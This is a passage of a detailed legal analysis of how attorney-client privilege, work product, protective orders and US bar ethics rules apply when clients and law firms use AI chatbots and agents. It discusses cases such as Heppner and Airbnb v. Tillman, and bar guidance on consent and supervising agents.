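Firms that want to rely on Kovel should expect a court to examine what the lawyer did. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* recommends genuine, documented direction and warns that adding a label afterwards won't work. It also says the lawyer must direct every step. An agent plans its own steps, so on that view a lawyer who gives it a goal and returns an hour later may have directed too little. No court has required that much, and it seems too strict even for human helpers, since lawyers don't supervise an accountant's every calculation. A written instruction that identifies the legal question, followed by a lawyer's review of the result,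 would be better evidence of direction than a general permission to use AI.

### Civil courts and work product

On the day of Rakoff's bench ruling, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Patti refused the demand mainly because it came after the deadline. He added that the information was irrelevant or not worth the burden, and that it was Warner's work product in any case. A waiver of that protection requires disclosure to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. Patti found that using ChatGPT had not met that test, and described AI programs as "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background".

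Warner and Heppner conflict less than their results suggest. In Warner, Patti was ruling on work product, and he cited the ordinary rule that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives attorney-client privilege, which would have helped the prosecutors in Heppner. Warner was also representing herself, so her notes recorded the thinking of the person running the case, as a lawyer's notes would. The motion was late as well, so Patti's views on AI were an alternative ground for his decision.

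Later civil rulings gave the argument more support. In *Morgan v. V2X* (30 March 2026), a Colorado federal court also protected the AI-assisted work of a litigant without a lawyer. The court reasoned that using AI technically discloses information to a third party, but that the information is very unlikely to reach an opponent (quoted in the law firm Crowell's tracker of these rulings, 2026). The litigant still had to name the AI tool he used, because he had not shown that its name would reveal his strategy. A New Mexico federal court adopted the same reasoning in *Tym v. Cerno* (22 April), according to Charlotin's *AI Privilege* database.

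Two state trial courts followed in June. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, in which the judge read the withheld ChatGPT conversations privately before ruling that they could qualify as work product. The user ran the business and was not a lawyer, so the reasoning is not limited to people who represent themselves. *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge still made the plaintiff disclose which documents exchanged in the case had been entered into ChatGPT. The ruling is a minute entry, a short note on the court's record, and carries less weight than a full opinion.

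The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. According to the law firm Jones Walker, her decision covered confidentiality as well as work product, which makes *Assini* the ruling most directly at odds with Rakoff's second ground. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* reports that she distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case. That distinction explains the disagreement on work product better than the one on confidentiality, because Claude's privacy policy applied equally to civil and criminal litigants.

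Commentary in August still focused on the two decisions from February. *Client Use of Generative AI During Litigation May Make Privileged Information Discoverable* (Below, 2026) described a developing split that depended on which platform the client used, what went into it, whether counsel directed the work and whether the result revealed legal strategy. *Protecting Privilege in the Age of AI* (Hernandez, 2026) advised tax professionals to change how they set up AI-assisted work because of the two rulings, although neither was a tax case.

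On 21 October, a Florida federal court accepted in *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach* that work-product protection can cover AI chats even without a lawyer's direction, contrary to *Heppner*. But it refused to protect all the defendant's chats as a class. He could claim protection only document by document, with evidence that he had prepared each one for litigation. A litigant who mixed case preparation with ordinary questions in one long chat would therefore have to separate the two.

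Lawyers' own prompts have a stronger claim to protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, a federal judge in California held in 2024 that prompts the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote to test ChatGPT were opinion work product, because they showed how the lawyers were thinking about the case. One entry in Charlotin's database, *United States v. Zhuo* (2 April 2026), may point the other way. According to the entry, a New York federal court suggested that legal advice associated with a lawyer's use of AI was not privileged, but the entry gives no reasoning, so it is hard to interpret.

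Giving the agent's work to an expert witness can expose the prompts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* (18 May 2026), a Connecticut federal court ordered the plaintiff to disclose any prompts its expert had used to select documents, or to certify after a proper search that there were none. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling that such prompts are part of the basis for an expert's opinion. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record of the prompts.

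None of this binds courts elsewhere. Neither Crowell nor Charlotin lists a decision by a US appeals court, though both lists miss some rulings. Heppner was still awaiting sentencing in late October (Kelly, 2026, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*), and a defendant ordinarily cannot appeal until sentenced.

### California and the United Kingdom

California law may protect clients more than the federal law that Rakoff applied. *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* (Ward, 2026), a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, starts with a client who typed the facts of a car crash into ChatGPT before she met her lawyer. Privilege in California comes from a statute, the Evidence Code. Section 952 allows a client to involve people reasonably necessary to pass information to the lawyer or to achieve the purpose of the consultation. Under section 917,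 an electronic communication does not lose its privilege merely because those who deliver or store it may have access to it.

These sections give a client a decent argument that the provider's access is harmless. Rakoff's first objection still applies, because the client must also have been communicating with a lawyer. Ward's client would have a stronger claim to privilege if she used the chat to draft what she meant to tell her lawyer than if she asked ChatGPT whether she had a case.

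The most direct judicial comment in the UK is a passage, quoted by Charlotin, from the Upper Tribunal's decision in the immigration case *R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (17 November 2025). In the tribunal's view, a lawyer who puts client letters or Home Office decisions into an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. The lawyer would have to tell their professional regulator and should consider consulting the ICO. The tribunal accepted "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot for tasks like summarising.

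Lawyers should take the warning seriously, but the passage is poor guidance on technology. ChatGPT is not open source in the usual sense, and typing a letter into it doesn't publish the letter. The tribunal seems to have used "open" to mean available to the general public. A product's name doesn't show whether it is open in that sense, since companies sell consumer and business versions under the same brand. A decision letter that the Home Office wrote to the client was also confidential but hardly privileged to begin with. The tribunal introduced the passage as an observation, so later courts can depart from it.

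English law requires a privileged document to remain confidential, but a client who shows it to someone in confidence for a limited purpose can often still withhold it from everyone else. An English court that looked closely at a provider's terms might therefore be less severe than the tribunal. But English law has no general equivalent of *Kovel*. Outside litigation, privilege covers communications between client and lawyer, and in *Prudential* (2013) the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it to accountants giving advice on tax law. Communications with other outsiders are generally privileged only if their dominant purpose is litigation. A client who consults a chatbot about a business deal without involving a lawyer therefore has little basis for claiming privilege.

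### Four ways of using the tool

The table gives the likely result in a US court. Work product is relevant only if the user expects litigation.

| Arrangement | Attorney-client privilege | Work product | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client alone, consumer account | Probably none | Likely in a civil case, doubtful in a criminal one | Fairly clear on privilege; trial courts disagree on work product |
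| Consumer account at counsel's direction | Uncertain | Likely | No direct ruling on privilege |
| Enterprise account used by the firm's lawyers | Probably kept | Likely | Ordinary principles support it; no direct ruling |
| Agent shared by several clients | Probably kept until something crosses to another client, then in real doubt | The same, with more danger if the other client is an opponent in litigation | No ruling |

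A client who uses a consumer account without a lawyer is in Heppner's situation. Only one full opinion rejects privilege on these facts, but the absence of a lawyer would count against privilege in any court that applied the usual test. Paying for the account may not help. According to the National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged*, opting out of training does not remove the provider's right to disclose data to the authorities or in response to legal process. If A's finance director used such an account to think through the bid, A probably could not withhold the chat. A would have a much better chance of withholding a chat written to prepare for a later civil lawsuit over the bid, if the chat were sought in that lawsuit.

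**A consumer account at counsel's direction.** If a lawyer instructs the client to use the account, the client is preparing the material at counsel's request, which was missing from Heppner's work-product claim. The instruction also helps to show that the client's purpose was to get the lawyer's advice. But it doesn't change the provider's privacy policy, so a court that followed Rakoff on confidentiality could deny attorney-client privilege and still protect the same chat as work product. In a criminal case the government is the opponent, so if the provider's terms allow it to give data to government bodies, prosecutors could also argue that disclosure to an opponent was likely. There is little reason to take this risk, since a lawyer who is already giving instructions can usually specify a better account.

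When a firm's lawyers enter text through an enterprise account, a contract limits what the provider may do with it. According to the National Law Review, ChatGPT Enterprise and Business and Claude's commercial plans exclude customers' data from training by default. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) likewise distinguishes consumer tools from enterprise tools used at counsel's direction. HSF Kramer is more cautious, because many enterprise contracts still let the provider disclose data in response to legal requests. That alone should not defeat confidentiality, since a firm's email host must also obey court orders and lawyers have not lost privilege by using email. A contract would be a more serious problem if it gave the provider a broad right to disclose data voluntarily or let the provider's staff read it for their own purposes.

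An enterprise contract improves confidentiality but does not by itself involve a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning applies to some enterprise services that non-lawyers use to ask legal questions. If a manager at B asks the company's own chatbot whether the bid would break competition law, the chat may be secure and still not be a communication with a lawyer. The article suggests setting up such chatbots to act for the legal department, with lawyers overseeing their use, which is an attempt to bring them within Kovel.

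**An agent shared by several clients.** Keeping A's and B's papers in one system should not in itself waive either client's privilege, since law firms have long stored different clients' papers on the same servers. But privilege requires A and its lawyers to actually keep their communications confidential. If B's team could retrieve A's emails at any time, an opponent might argue that they had not done so. A's best answer is that the privilege belongs to A, which never agreed to let B's team see its papers. A careless search by the firm's software is not a decision by A to give up its rights. Once the $42 reaches B, however, a court would probably apply the usual test for accidental disclosure.

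The waiver test that protected Warner could hurt A here. Warner kept work-product protection because ChatGPT was unlikely to pass her material to her opponent. If A and B sue each other over the target, an agent that works for both could plausibly pass A's material to B, and B would argue that A had therefore waived protection.

B might also argue that it and A were joint clients. In the United States, clients who hire one lawyer together on a common matter usually can't assert privilege against each other in a later dispute between them. A and B hired the firm separately, as rivals, and agreed to keep their information separate, so the argument should fail. It would be harder to answer if the agent had in practice kept one set of notes on "the bidders".

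Such notes would also make the privilege hard to prove. A court that followed Fontainebleau would want evidence of privilege for each document. For a note recording that bidders will probably stop near $42, the firm would have to show whose confidential information it contains, which lawyer's work produced it and who has read it since. If the note draws on both A's and B's emails, each client may have a claim to withhold it from the other, and the firm could not produce it for either without the other's consent.

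## Giving an agent documents covered by a court order

During a US lawsuit, a law firm also holds confidential documents from the other side. In discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange evidence, each side may have to hand over contracts, accounts and personnel records that it would otherwise keep private. A protective order is a court order that limits what a party may do with confidential documents it receives from its opponent. The firm's client can't waive these limits, because they protect the opponent.

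### What the order restricts

The form order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* has typical terms. A party may use its opponent's confidential documents only for that lawsuit. It may show them only to people on an agreed list, such as the lawyers, court staff and experts who have signed an undertaking, and the lawyers must record who has had access. When the case ends, the party must return or destroy the documents and any copies. Copies include extracts, summaries and descriptions that contain the confidential information, so an agent's saved notes would often count as copies.

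Suppose the target company sues A to stop the bid and gives A's lawyers its internal valuation under an order like this. If the agent uses the valuation for B's memo, the firm has broken the order by using the document outside the lawsuit, even if the memo never leaves the firm.

The agent's provider doesn't fit easily on the agreed list. The Kansas form includes companies that supply litigation services, but only those "retained or employed specifically in connection with this litigation", and a firm usually buys an agent for all its work. An older order that doesn't mention AI may still restrict its use. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado noted that a general ban on disclosure may already forbid sending confidential information to an AI provider that stores it. Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange's *Don’t Let AI Violate the Court’s Protective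 Order* (2026) similarly warns lawyers about uploading documents.

A chatbot user chooses which documents to share, but a desktop agent chooses which files to read once the user has given it access to a folder. A party could claim to have disclosed nothing because the files stay on the user's computer, even though the agent may send passages from them to a model on the provider's servers.

### Airbnb v. Tillman

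Alan Tillman, who represents himself, made this argument in a trademark case that Airbnb brought against him in the federal court for Kansas. The parties disputed an optional clause on AI that the court had added to its form order on 31 December 2025. Under the form, a party that submits confidential information to an AI tool must ensure that it can delete all the information from the tool when the case ends, that nobody outside the agreed list can see the information or the tool's results, and that it uses the tool in a secure environment.

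Airbnb and Tillman changed this clause before the court entered their order on 6 March 2026. Robinson reports that their version required a party that "intends to submit" confidential material to "first certify in writing" each safeguard to the side that produced the documents. Tillman would therefore break the order by submitting any confidential material without a certificate, however secure his tool was, whereas under the original wording Airbnb might have had to argue about whether the tool was secure.

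Airbnb then produced marketing data, campaign reports, settlement agreements, enforcement correspondence and an expert's report. On 22 April it emailed Tillman to remind him of the steps he had to take "before uploading" its documents to an AI tool, and he promised to comply.

When Airbnb's lawyers questioned him under oath on 29 July, Tillman said that ChatGPT had helped him draft "pretty much every document" in the case. He insisted that "nothing has been uploaded", because Airbnb's files were on his own hard drive, and argued that the order covered only uploading. When pressed about the expert report, he acknowledged that AI had examined it. In an email on 12 August, he said that he kept the case papers, including every file Airbnb had marked confidential, in a folder on his D: drive, and that Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, had permission to open that folder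 when it worked on the case. He later said that he ran Codex through a ChatGPT account of at least the Business level.

Airbnb's own email used the word "uploading", but the clause used "submit". The defence also has a technical weakness because Codex normally uses models on OpenAI's servers. Text from the expert report had therefore probably left Tillman's computer, even though he never uploaded the file himself.

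Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland said at a hearing on 8 September that she could not believe, "under any read of the English language", that giving Codex access to all of Airbnb's confidential documents was not submitting them. On 7 October the court temporarily barred both sides from giving an AI platform access to the other's confidential information. Wieland ruled on 2 December that Tillman had violated the protective order.

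Tillman had asked her to rewrite the clause so that an AI program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a document would count as submission even if the file stayed local. She found this unnecessary and pointed out that his definition would still have covered his conduct, because Codex had intentionally reviewed Airbnb's documents. The case therefore didn't settle whether giving an agent permission to open a folder counts as submission if the agent never reads anything in it. Wieland's remark in September suggests she would say it does.

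Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using any AI-enabled program to access or review Airbnb's confidential material. He must move the files where his AI tools can't reach them and pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. The ban could be awkward to follow, since many ordinary document readers and search programs now include AI features. Wieland refused to ban all his AI use in the case, so he can still use it for legal research or for his own papers. She also did not strike out the filings AI had helped him write.

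Tillman's deadlines for complying run from 9 to 31 December 2026. Either side can file objections to the order with the district judge under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 72(a), normally within 14 days of receiving it. The district judge would change the order only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law.

### Who could certify the provider's backups?

Tillman told Airbnb that he could erase his case folder and the results saved on his computer, but wrote that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". The clause required him to certify that he could delete *all* the confidential information from the tool, so he could not honestly have signed it.

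Hardly any user could certify that a provider has deleted a particular report. A large law firm has more bargaining power than Tillman and probably a better contract, but it can't inspect the provider's backups either. It can certify what the provider has promised and which settings the firm has chosen. An outside auditor might check that the provider's deletion process generally works. That would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't prove that a particular report had been deleted.

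OpenAI is the obvious candidate to certify its own systems, but it is not a party to the case. The Kansas guidelines forbid a protective order from claiming to bind outsiders, though an outsider can agree to its terms by signing a separate form. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, describes stricter orders from two criminal cases in the Western District of Washington. They prohibit loading protected material into an AI tool if anyone who keeps rights to the data has not explicitly agreed to be covered by the order. Bush expects most commercial providers to refuse to be bound by an order in a single case.

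A party that can't give the required certificate should say so before connecting the agent and ask to make a promise it can keep instead. Otherwise, a careful user who admits being unsure about backups can't use the tool, though others may sign without checking.

### The conditions in Morgan and Jeffries

Two orders from March 2026 handle this uncertainty differently. In *Morgan*, an employment discrimination case, both sides wanted a clause on AI but disagreed on the wording. Archie Morgan, who represented himself, proposed allowing tools in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" unless the provider's terms let the provider train models on the data or have staff review the data. Magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell thought this clause dealt mainly with unauthorised access and did too little about what the provider itself might do. V2X, his former employer, offered a more detailed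 clause, which the judge found over-engineered and tailored to V2X's own contracts with AI providers.

The judge's own clause allows a party to put confidential information into an AI tool only if a contract bars the provider from storing or using the inputs to train or improve its model. The contract must also bar disclosure to third parties unless it is essential to delivering the service, and those third parties must accept protections at least as strong as the order's. The party must be able to have the information deleted on request and must keep written documentation of these terms.

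The judge acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, and that a person without a lawyer might be unable to buy an enterprise account. To limit the disadvantage, the judge left Morgan free to use AI on other material and warned both sides not to mark too much as confidential. Morgan had ten days to name any AI tool he had already used on V2X's information, and V2X then had a further ten days to say whether it wanted another remedy.

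The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, where people living within three miles of a chemical plant had sued its owners over toxic emissions. The protective order already required a party to notify the others before using an AI tool on confidential information and to let them object. It also required a secure environment and deletion at the end of the case, and it banned training except for a tool used only in that lawsuit. On 25 March, magistrate judge Angel Mitchell extended these rules to everything produced in discovery, confidential or not. According to Mealey's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026), the notice must be in writing.

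The result is odd, because a party may still post the non-confidential documents on a public website. The residents argued that an AI tool could do no more harm than that. Mitchell replied that an open AI tool could gather information in one place on a new scale and that nobody could effectively withdraw it. But withdrawing a document from the public internet is hardly easier. The residents never directly answered the claim that deletion from open tools was practically impossible, so Mitchell accepted it. The ruling is therefore not strong evidence about how such tools work.

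Mitchell's argument about incentives is better. Companies often have to hand over files that contain mostly irrelevant information. If they expect opponents to feed everything into public AI tools, they may produce less or black out more.

Commentators differ on how far the decision reaches. Boehning and Toal (2026) conclude in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials* that courts can adapt protective orders to AI, a lesson they consider relevant to all cases. Bush warns that a party asking for the same restrictions in a routine contract dispute may look obstructive. The decision supports Bush's caution, because Mitchell relied on risks "in this particular case", including the defendants' place in a critical industry and possible breaches of privacy law.

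| Clause | When it applies | Training | Deletion | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas form | A party submits confidential information to an AI tool | No express rule | User must be able to delete everything, and do so when the case ends | None specified |
| Airbnb | A party intends to submit confidential information | No express rule reported | User must be able to delete everything | Written certificate to the other side beforehand |
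| Morgan | A party inputs, uploads or submits confidential information | Provider's contract must forbid it | Contract must allow deletion on request | User keeps a written record of the contract terms |
| Jeffries, as amended | A party intends to use an AI tool on any discovery material | Allowed only for a tool used solely in the case | User must delete the material when the case ends | Written notice beforehand, with a chance to object |

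### What a clause on agents must settle

The parties need to agree on what counts as access. V2X's rejected draft covered software that would "transfer, transmit, send or allow access to" confidential information. The phrase "allow access to" would have answered Tillman's defence in advance, but the Colorado judge's clause covers only "input, upload, or submit". A clause could provide that an agent has access once it has permission to open a folder, whether or not it opens anything. This rule would be strict but easy to check from the permission settings. If a firm's agent searches the whole document store, saving the target's valuation there would give the agent access, so the firm would have to meet the clause's conditions first or save the valuation somewhere the agent can't reach.

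A ban on training is also too narrow for an agent with persistent memory. The agent could save the target's valuation in a note and use it for B next week without anyone training a model. The clause should also require that notes, index entries and stored answers be used only for the lawsuit.

The wording in *Morgan* is ambiguous about retention. A contract that forbids "storing or using inputs to train or improve" a model might still let the provider store them for another purpose, such as checking for misuse. If the clause is read to forbid all storage, it normally excludes services with a minimum retention period, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Parties can avoid this ambiguity by stating how long the provider may keep the material and why. They should also cover outside tools such as web search, because it is doubtful whether disclosure to the companies that run them is "essential" to the service.

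Deletion has to cover the index, saved notes, logs and provider's copies as well as the original folder. The Kansas form lets lawyers keep their work product after the case if it doesn't reproduce substantial portions of the confidential documents word for word. A lawyer's memo based on an agent's summary might qualify, but it is unclear whether notes that the agent wrote unprompted would. The clause should specify whether lawyers can keep such notes.

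Someone may later have to prove what the agent read. Bush recommends keeping a running log of each AI platform, the dates of use and the contract protections. For an agent, the log should also list the folders the agent could open and the files it opened. File names and times are usually enough, so the log need not copy the text.

Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* (2026) advises parties to define these safeguards directly instead of listing products. Product lists can go out of date. V2X's draft, for example, named Bard after Google had already renamed it Gemini.

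The clause must also specify who vouches for the safeguards and how strong that assurance must be. Nelson Mullins' *Consider Secure or Closed AI Systems* (2026) describes a June order in *Velez v. OnePlus*, a New York federal case, under which the user needs only a good-faith basis to believe that the provider's contract forbids general model training on the material. The Airbnb clause is stricter on this point. A party using an agent could certify the folder permissions, notes and local copies, which the party controls, and attach the provider's written commitments on retention and backups. The opponent could then object to those commitments before the agent opened the folder.

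## Meeting a lawyer's duties of confidentiality, consent and supervision

A protective order covers papers that a law firm receives from an opponent. For its own clients' papers, the firm must apply its professional rules, most of which predate language models. A US lawyer using an agent has to examine the provider, decide whether clients must consent, limit what the agent may do, supervise it and keep a record.

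### The rules and their legal force

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind lawyers only where a state adopts them, and every state now has its own version. Five matter most here:

- Rule 1.1 requires competence, and a comment extends this to the benefits and risks of relevant technology.
- Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients informed and to consult them about how the work will proceed.
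- Rule 1.6 sets out the duty of confidentiality. Paragraph (a) forbids revealing client information unless the client gives informed consent, the work impliedly authorises the disclosure, or a listed exception applies. Paragraph (c) separately requires reasonable efforts to prevent leaks.
- Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to take measures that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules.
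- Rule 5.3 extends similar responsibilities to nonlawyers, including outside companies that the firm hires.

The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024. ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, according to Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, and the committee acknowledged that changes in the technology might alter its conclusions. Opinion 512 gives no separate rules for agents. It still appears to be the ABA's main opinion on generative AI, and the Alabama State Bar relied on it in 2026. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar Association committee wants the Model Rules to cover AI.

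State bars have gone further on agents, mostly through advice. California's guidance of May 2026 replaced a 2023 version. According to Mohebbi and Brewer's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, it responds to a directive the state's Supreme Court issued in August 2025. The State Bar is separately considering how to bring AI into California's binding rules. Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 applies existing duties without creating new ones. New York's guidelines, which the state bar's House of Delegates approved on 31 October 2026, do not amend the state's rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) explains.

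Florida's opinion on AI agents is only a proposal. Robert reported on 3 December 2026 that a review committee of the Florida Bar's board would vote on it the following week. If the committee approves the draft, the board will probably hold a final vote in the spring. Until then, Florida lawyers have Opinion 24-1 on generative AI (Florida Bar, 2024), which is advisory.

A lawyer can face discipline for conduct that an advisory opinion warns against. The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Before You Prompt* notes that Opinion 24-1 is advisory but the duties it explains are binding. A disciplinary body would charge the lawyer with breaking the confidentiality rule, and could use the opinion to show that the danger was well known.

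### Examining the provider and its terms

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer should read and understand a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and contract, or consult someone who does. The Florida Bar tells lawyers to research how long a program keeps data, who it shares the data with and whether it learns from the data. The State Bar of California says lawyers should not rely only on "generalized marketing assurances" and suggests that they may need help from an IT or security expert. It also warns that a user may accept a product's terms by using it. A lawyer who switches on a new feature could therefore commit the firm to terms that nobody there has read.

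The ABA committee also drew on its older advice about outside services. Under that advice, the provider should owe the firm an enforceable duty of confidentiality and should tell the firm about security breaches and legal demands for client information. The firm should find out whether the provider claims rights over that information and what happens to it when the contract ends. Notice of legal demands is especially important for privilege, because if someone subpoenas A's bid papers from the provider, A can object in time only if the firm learns of it before the provider complies.

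One agent may need several such reviews, because the company selling it may buy the model from a second company, web search from a third and meeting transcription from a fourth. A strict contract with the seller doesn't help much if the transcription company can keep recordings of A's board meetings.

The review also goes out of date. California's guidance calls for periodic reassessment because updates and model changes can alter what a system does, and it mentions reassessment when a firm uses the system for a new legal task. Changing models can also change the terms. For example, moving to Claude Fable 5.2 would ordinarily end a firm's zero-retention arrangement. Some agent products choose among several models automatically, so a firm should check the terms for every model the product may use.

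### Deciding whether the client must consent

Opinion 512 is strictest about self-learning tools, which take in what users enter and may reproduce it later. The opinion describes how such a tool could expose a client's information even if nobody outside the firm uses it. One lawyer enters the information, and the tool later includes it in an answer to a colleague on another matter. An information barrier may bar that colleague from seeing it, or the colleague may not recognise it as another client's secret and may send it to a client or file it in court. The opinion therefore requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the representation into such a tool.

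Many firms would answer that their provider does not train its models on customers' data. That addresses the fear that A's $42 ceiling will turn up in a stranger's chat, but not the agent's own saved notes. The committee did not discuss persistent memory, but its reasoning depends on whether a later user might receive what an earlier one entered. By that reasoning, an agent whose memory spans several clients' matters should count as a self-learning tool.

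Opinion 512, as quoted by the Illinois ARDC, the state's lawyer-discipline agency, lists what a client must hear to give informed consent. The list includes the lawyer's best judgment about why to use the tool, the kinds of information it will disclose and how others might use that information against the client. The lawyer must also explain the tool's benefits and, under the Model Rules' general definition of informed consent, the reasonably available alternatives.

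A standard sentence in an engagement letter, such as "we may use artificial intelligence in providing our services", contains almost none of this, so the ABA committee held that boilerplate is not enough. The client can't tell whether the firm means a spell checker or an agent with access to every file. A lawyer advising A would have to explain that the agent will hold A's price limit, that lawyers for B and C use the same agent, and that a fault in its access controls could reveal the limit to them. The lawyer should also say how much time the agent is likely to save and offer to do the work without it.

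The explanation also goes out of date. A's consent in January to a research chatbot does not cover an agent that gained access to A's mailbox in June.

Each client can consent only for its own information, so A's consent doesn't cover D's. When the firm explains the risk to D, a lender, it can't disclose the three confidential takeover bids to show who else uses the agent. It can say that teams acting for other clients use the same system and describe what would happen if the separation failed. If D couldn't make a sensible decision without the confidential details, the firm should keep D's file out of the shared agent.

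Some state bars set different consent rules from the ABA's. California forbids lawyers to enter confidential information into a tool that "may present material risks" to confidentiality or security unless the client gives informed consent, so a lawyer who has checked a tool and found no material risk can use it without consent. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026) leaves out the words about material risks, which makes the rule seem to require consent for every use. Florida's Opinion 24-1 recommends consent when using an outside company's program would disclose confidential information. The Illinois ARDC acknowledges that offering consent or an opt-out is sometimes infeasible, and encourages lawyers to rely on enterprise-level safeguards in those cases.

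Critics of Opinion 512 argue that it requires consent too readily. Rule 1.6 already permits disclosures that are impliedly authorised to carry out the work, so a lawyer can send papers to a copying company without asking the client each time. In 1999 the ABA committee accepted unencrypted email for most client communications because it found that email offered a reasonable expectation of privacy. If a firm asks clients to approve every AI feature, their consent may also mean very little.

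An agent that handles one matter under a strict contract is comparable to email, so implied authorisation should usually be enough. The comparison is a poor one if the agent's memory is shared among rival bidders, because an email host doesn't reuse one customer's message when writing for another. Consent is also a poor solution to that problem. A client might knowingly accept the risk, but most who understood it would ask the firm to separate the files.

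Even where a lawyer doesn't need consent, Rule 1.4 may require the lawyer to tell the client about the agent. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer must answer truthfully if a client asks about AI, and must consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the representation. How high B should bid is clearly such a decision, so a memo on it would require consultation. California requires lawyers to *consider* telling clients and to obey any instructions limiting the use of AI. Florida's draft recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with a lawyer. It also recommends warning them that their chats with an outside provider may not be privileged.

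### Limiting what the agent may do

California's guidance sets the most detailed limits on agents. Lawyers must evaluate and restrict an agent's access to email, client files and other internal systems. They may not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice or act as a client's representative without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer. An agent may not file documents, communicate with a court or make representations for the lawyer on its own. It also may not send client information outside the firm autonomously without "appropriate safeguards and human review", and the guidance contains no exception for clients who accept the risk.

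The rule on sending information is harder to apply than it looks because it covers actions a firm may think of as routine administration. For example, an agent that arranges meetings might invite A's bankers and a lender's lawyers to a call titled "Financing at $42". That invitation is an automated communication containing client information, so a person should check it before it is sent. The rule also covers a web search containing A's price.

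Read literally, the rule would cover each request the agent sends to the provider's model. The committee can't have meant a lawyer to approve every one, because elsewhere it allows client information in properly vetted tools. A sensible reading is that the firm reviews the provider once, through the contract and settings, and reviews messages to everyone else individually. Individual review would be too slow for web searches, so the firm would do better to block queries containing client names, code names or figures.

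Florida's draft instead reserves certain work for lawyers. According to Robert, agents should never take depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. California's guidance would probably permit an agent to draft each message in a settlement negotiation for a lawyer to read, edit and send. Under the Florida draft, whether this is allowed depends on whether the agent or the lawyer is negotiating, and a lawyer who approves every message unchanged would have trouble showing that the agent isn't the one negotiating.

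The Florida approach is easier to state but covers confidentiality less well. An agent can disclose A's ceiling in a calendar invitation without exercising any legal judgment. Suggesting deposition questions takes a good deal of judgment, but it reveals nothing if only A's lawyer sees them.

Some bars accept AI agents that deal directly with the public. Oregon's bar did so for client intake, with conditions, in an opinion described in NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026).

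### Supervising the agent

Rule 5.3 was written for people and companies that help lawyers, so it is unclear whether it covers software. The New York State Bar Association groups nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems in Guideline 9D, on supervision, and gives "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act" its own guideline, 9E. Both are separate from Guidelines 6A and 6B, which cover data governance and preserving confidentiality when using AI tools. California's committee instead bases supervision of "technological agents" on the duty of competence and applies Rule 5.3 only to the people who use them.

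The difference affects who is at fault. Rule 5.3 focuses on the managers who chose the system and the lawyers who directly supervise its work. Competence is a personal duty of every lawyer, so under California's approach a junior lawyer who uses a badly configured agent can't simply blame the IT committee. California also forbids junior lawyers to use an agent in breach of the rules, even if a senior lawyer tells them to.

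Both kinds of supervision are necessary because individual lawyers and managers see different things. A's lawyer can check whether an outgoing email contains more than the recipient needs, but usually can't see whether B's team has been retrieving A's papers. Someone responsible for the whole system has to check that by testing the access settings and reading the search logs. Rule 5.1 makes managers responsible for setting up such checks, and California adds written policies and regular training, both of which firms should update as the systems change.

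California calls for "meaningful" review but gives no test for it. If an agent prepares 200 emails a day and a lawyer approves each within two seconds, the lawyer is hardly reviewing them. Such quick approval is also hard to reconcile with the New York bar's aim to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands", quoted in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026). The firm could let the agent send fixed messages that contain no client information, such as an acknowledgment of receipt, without approval. A lawyer would then have time to read the rest properly.

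When a firm advises two bidders, A and B, B's lawyer should not check B's memo for A's secrets, so if the software flags a possible leak, it should hold the memo and alert someone who works for neither bidder.

### Keeping a record

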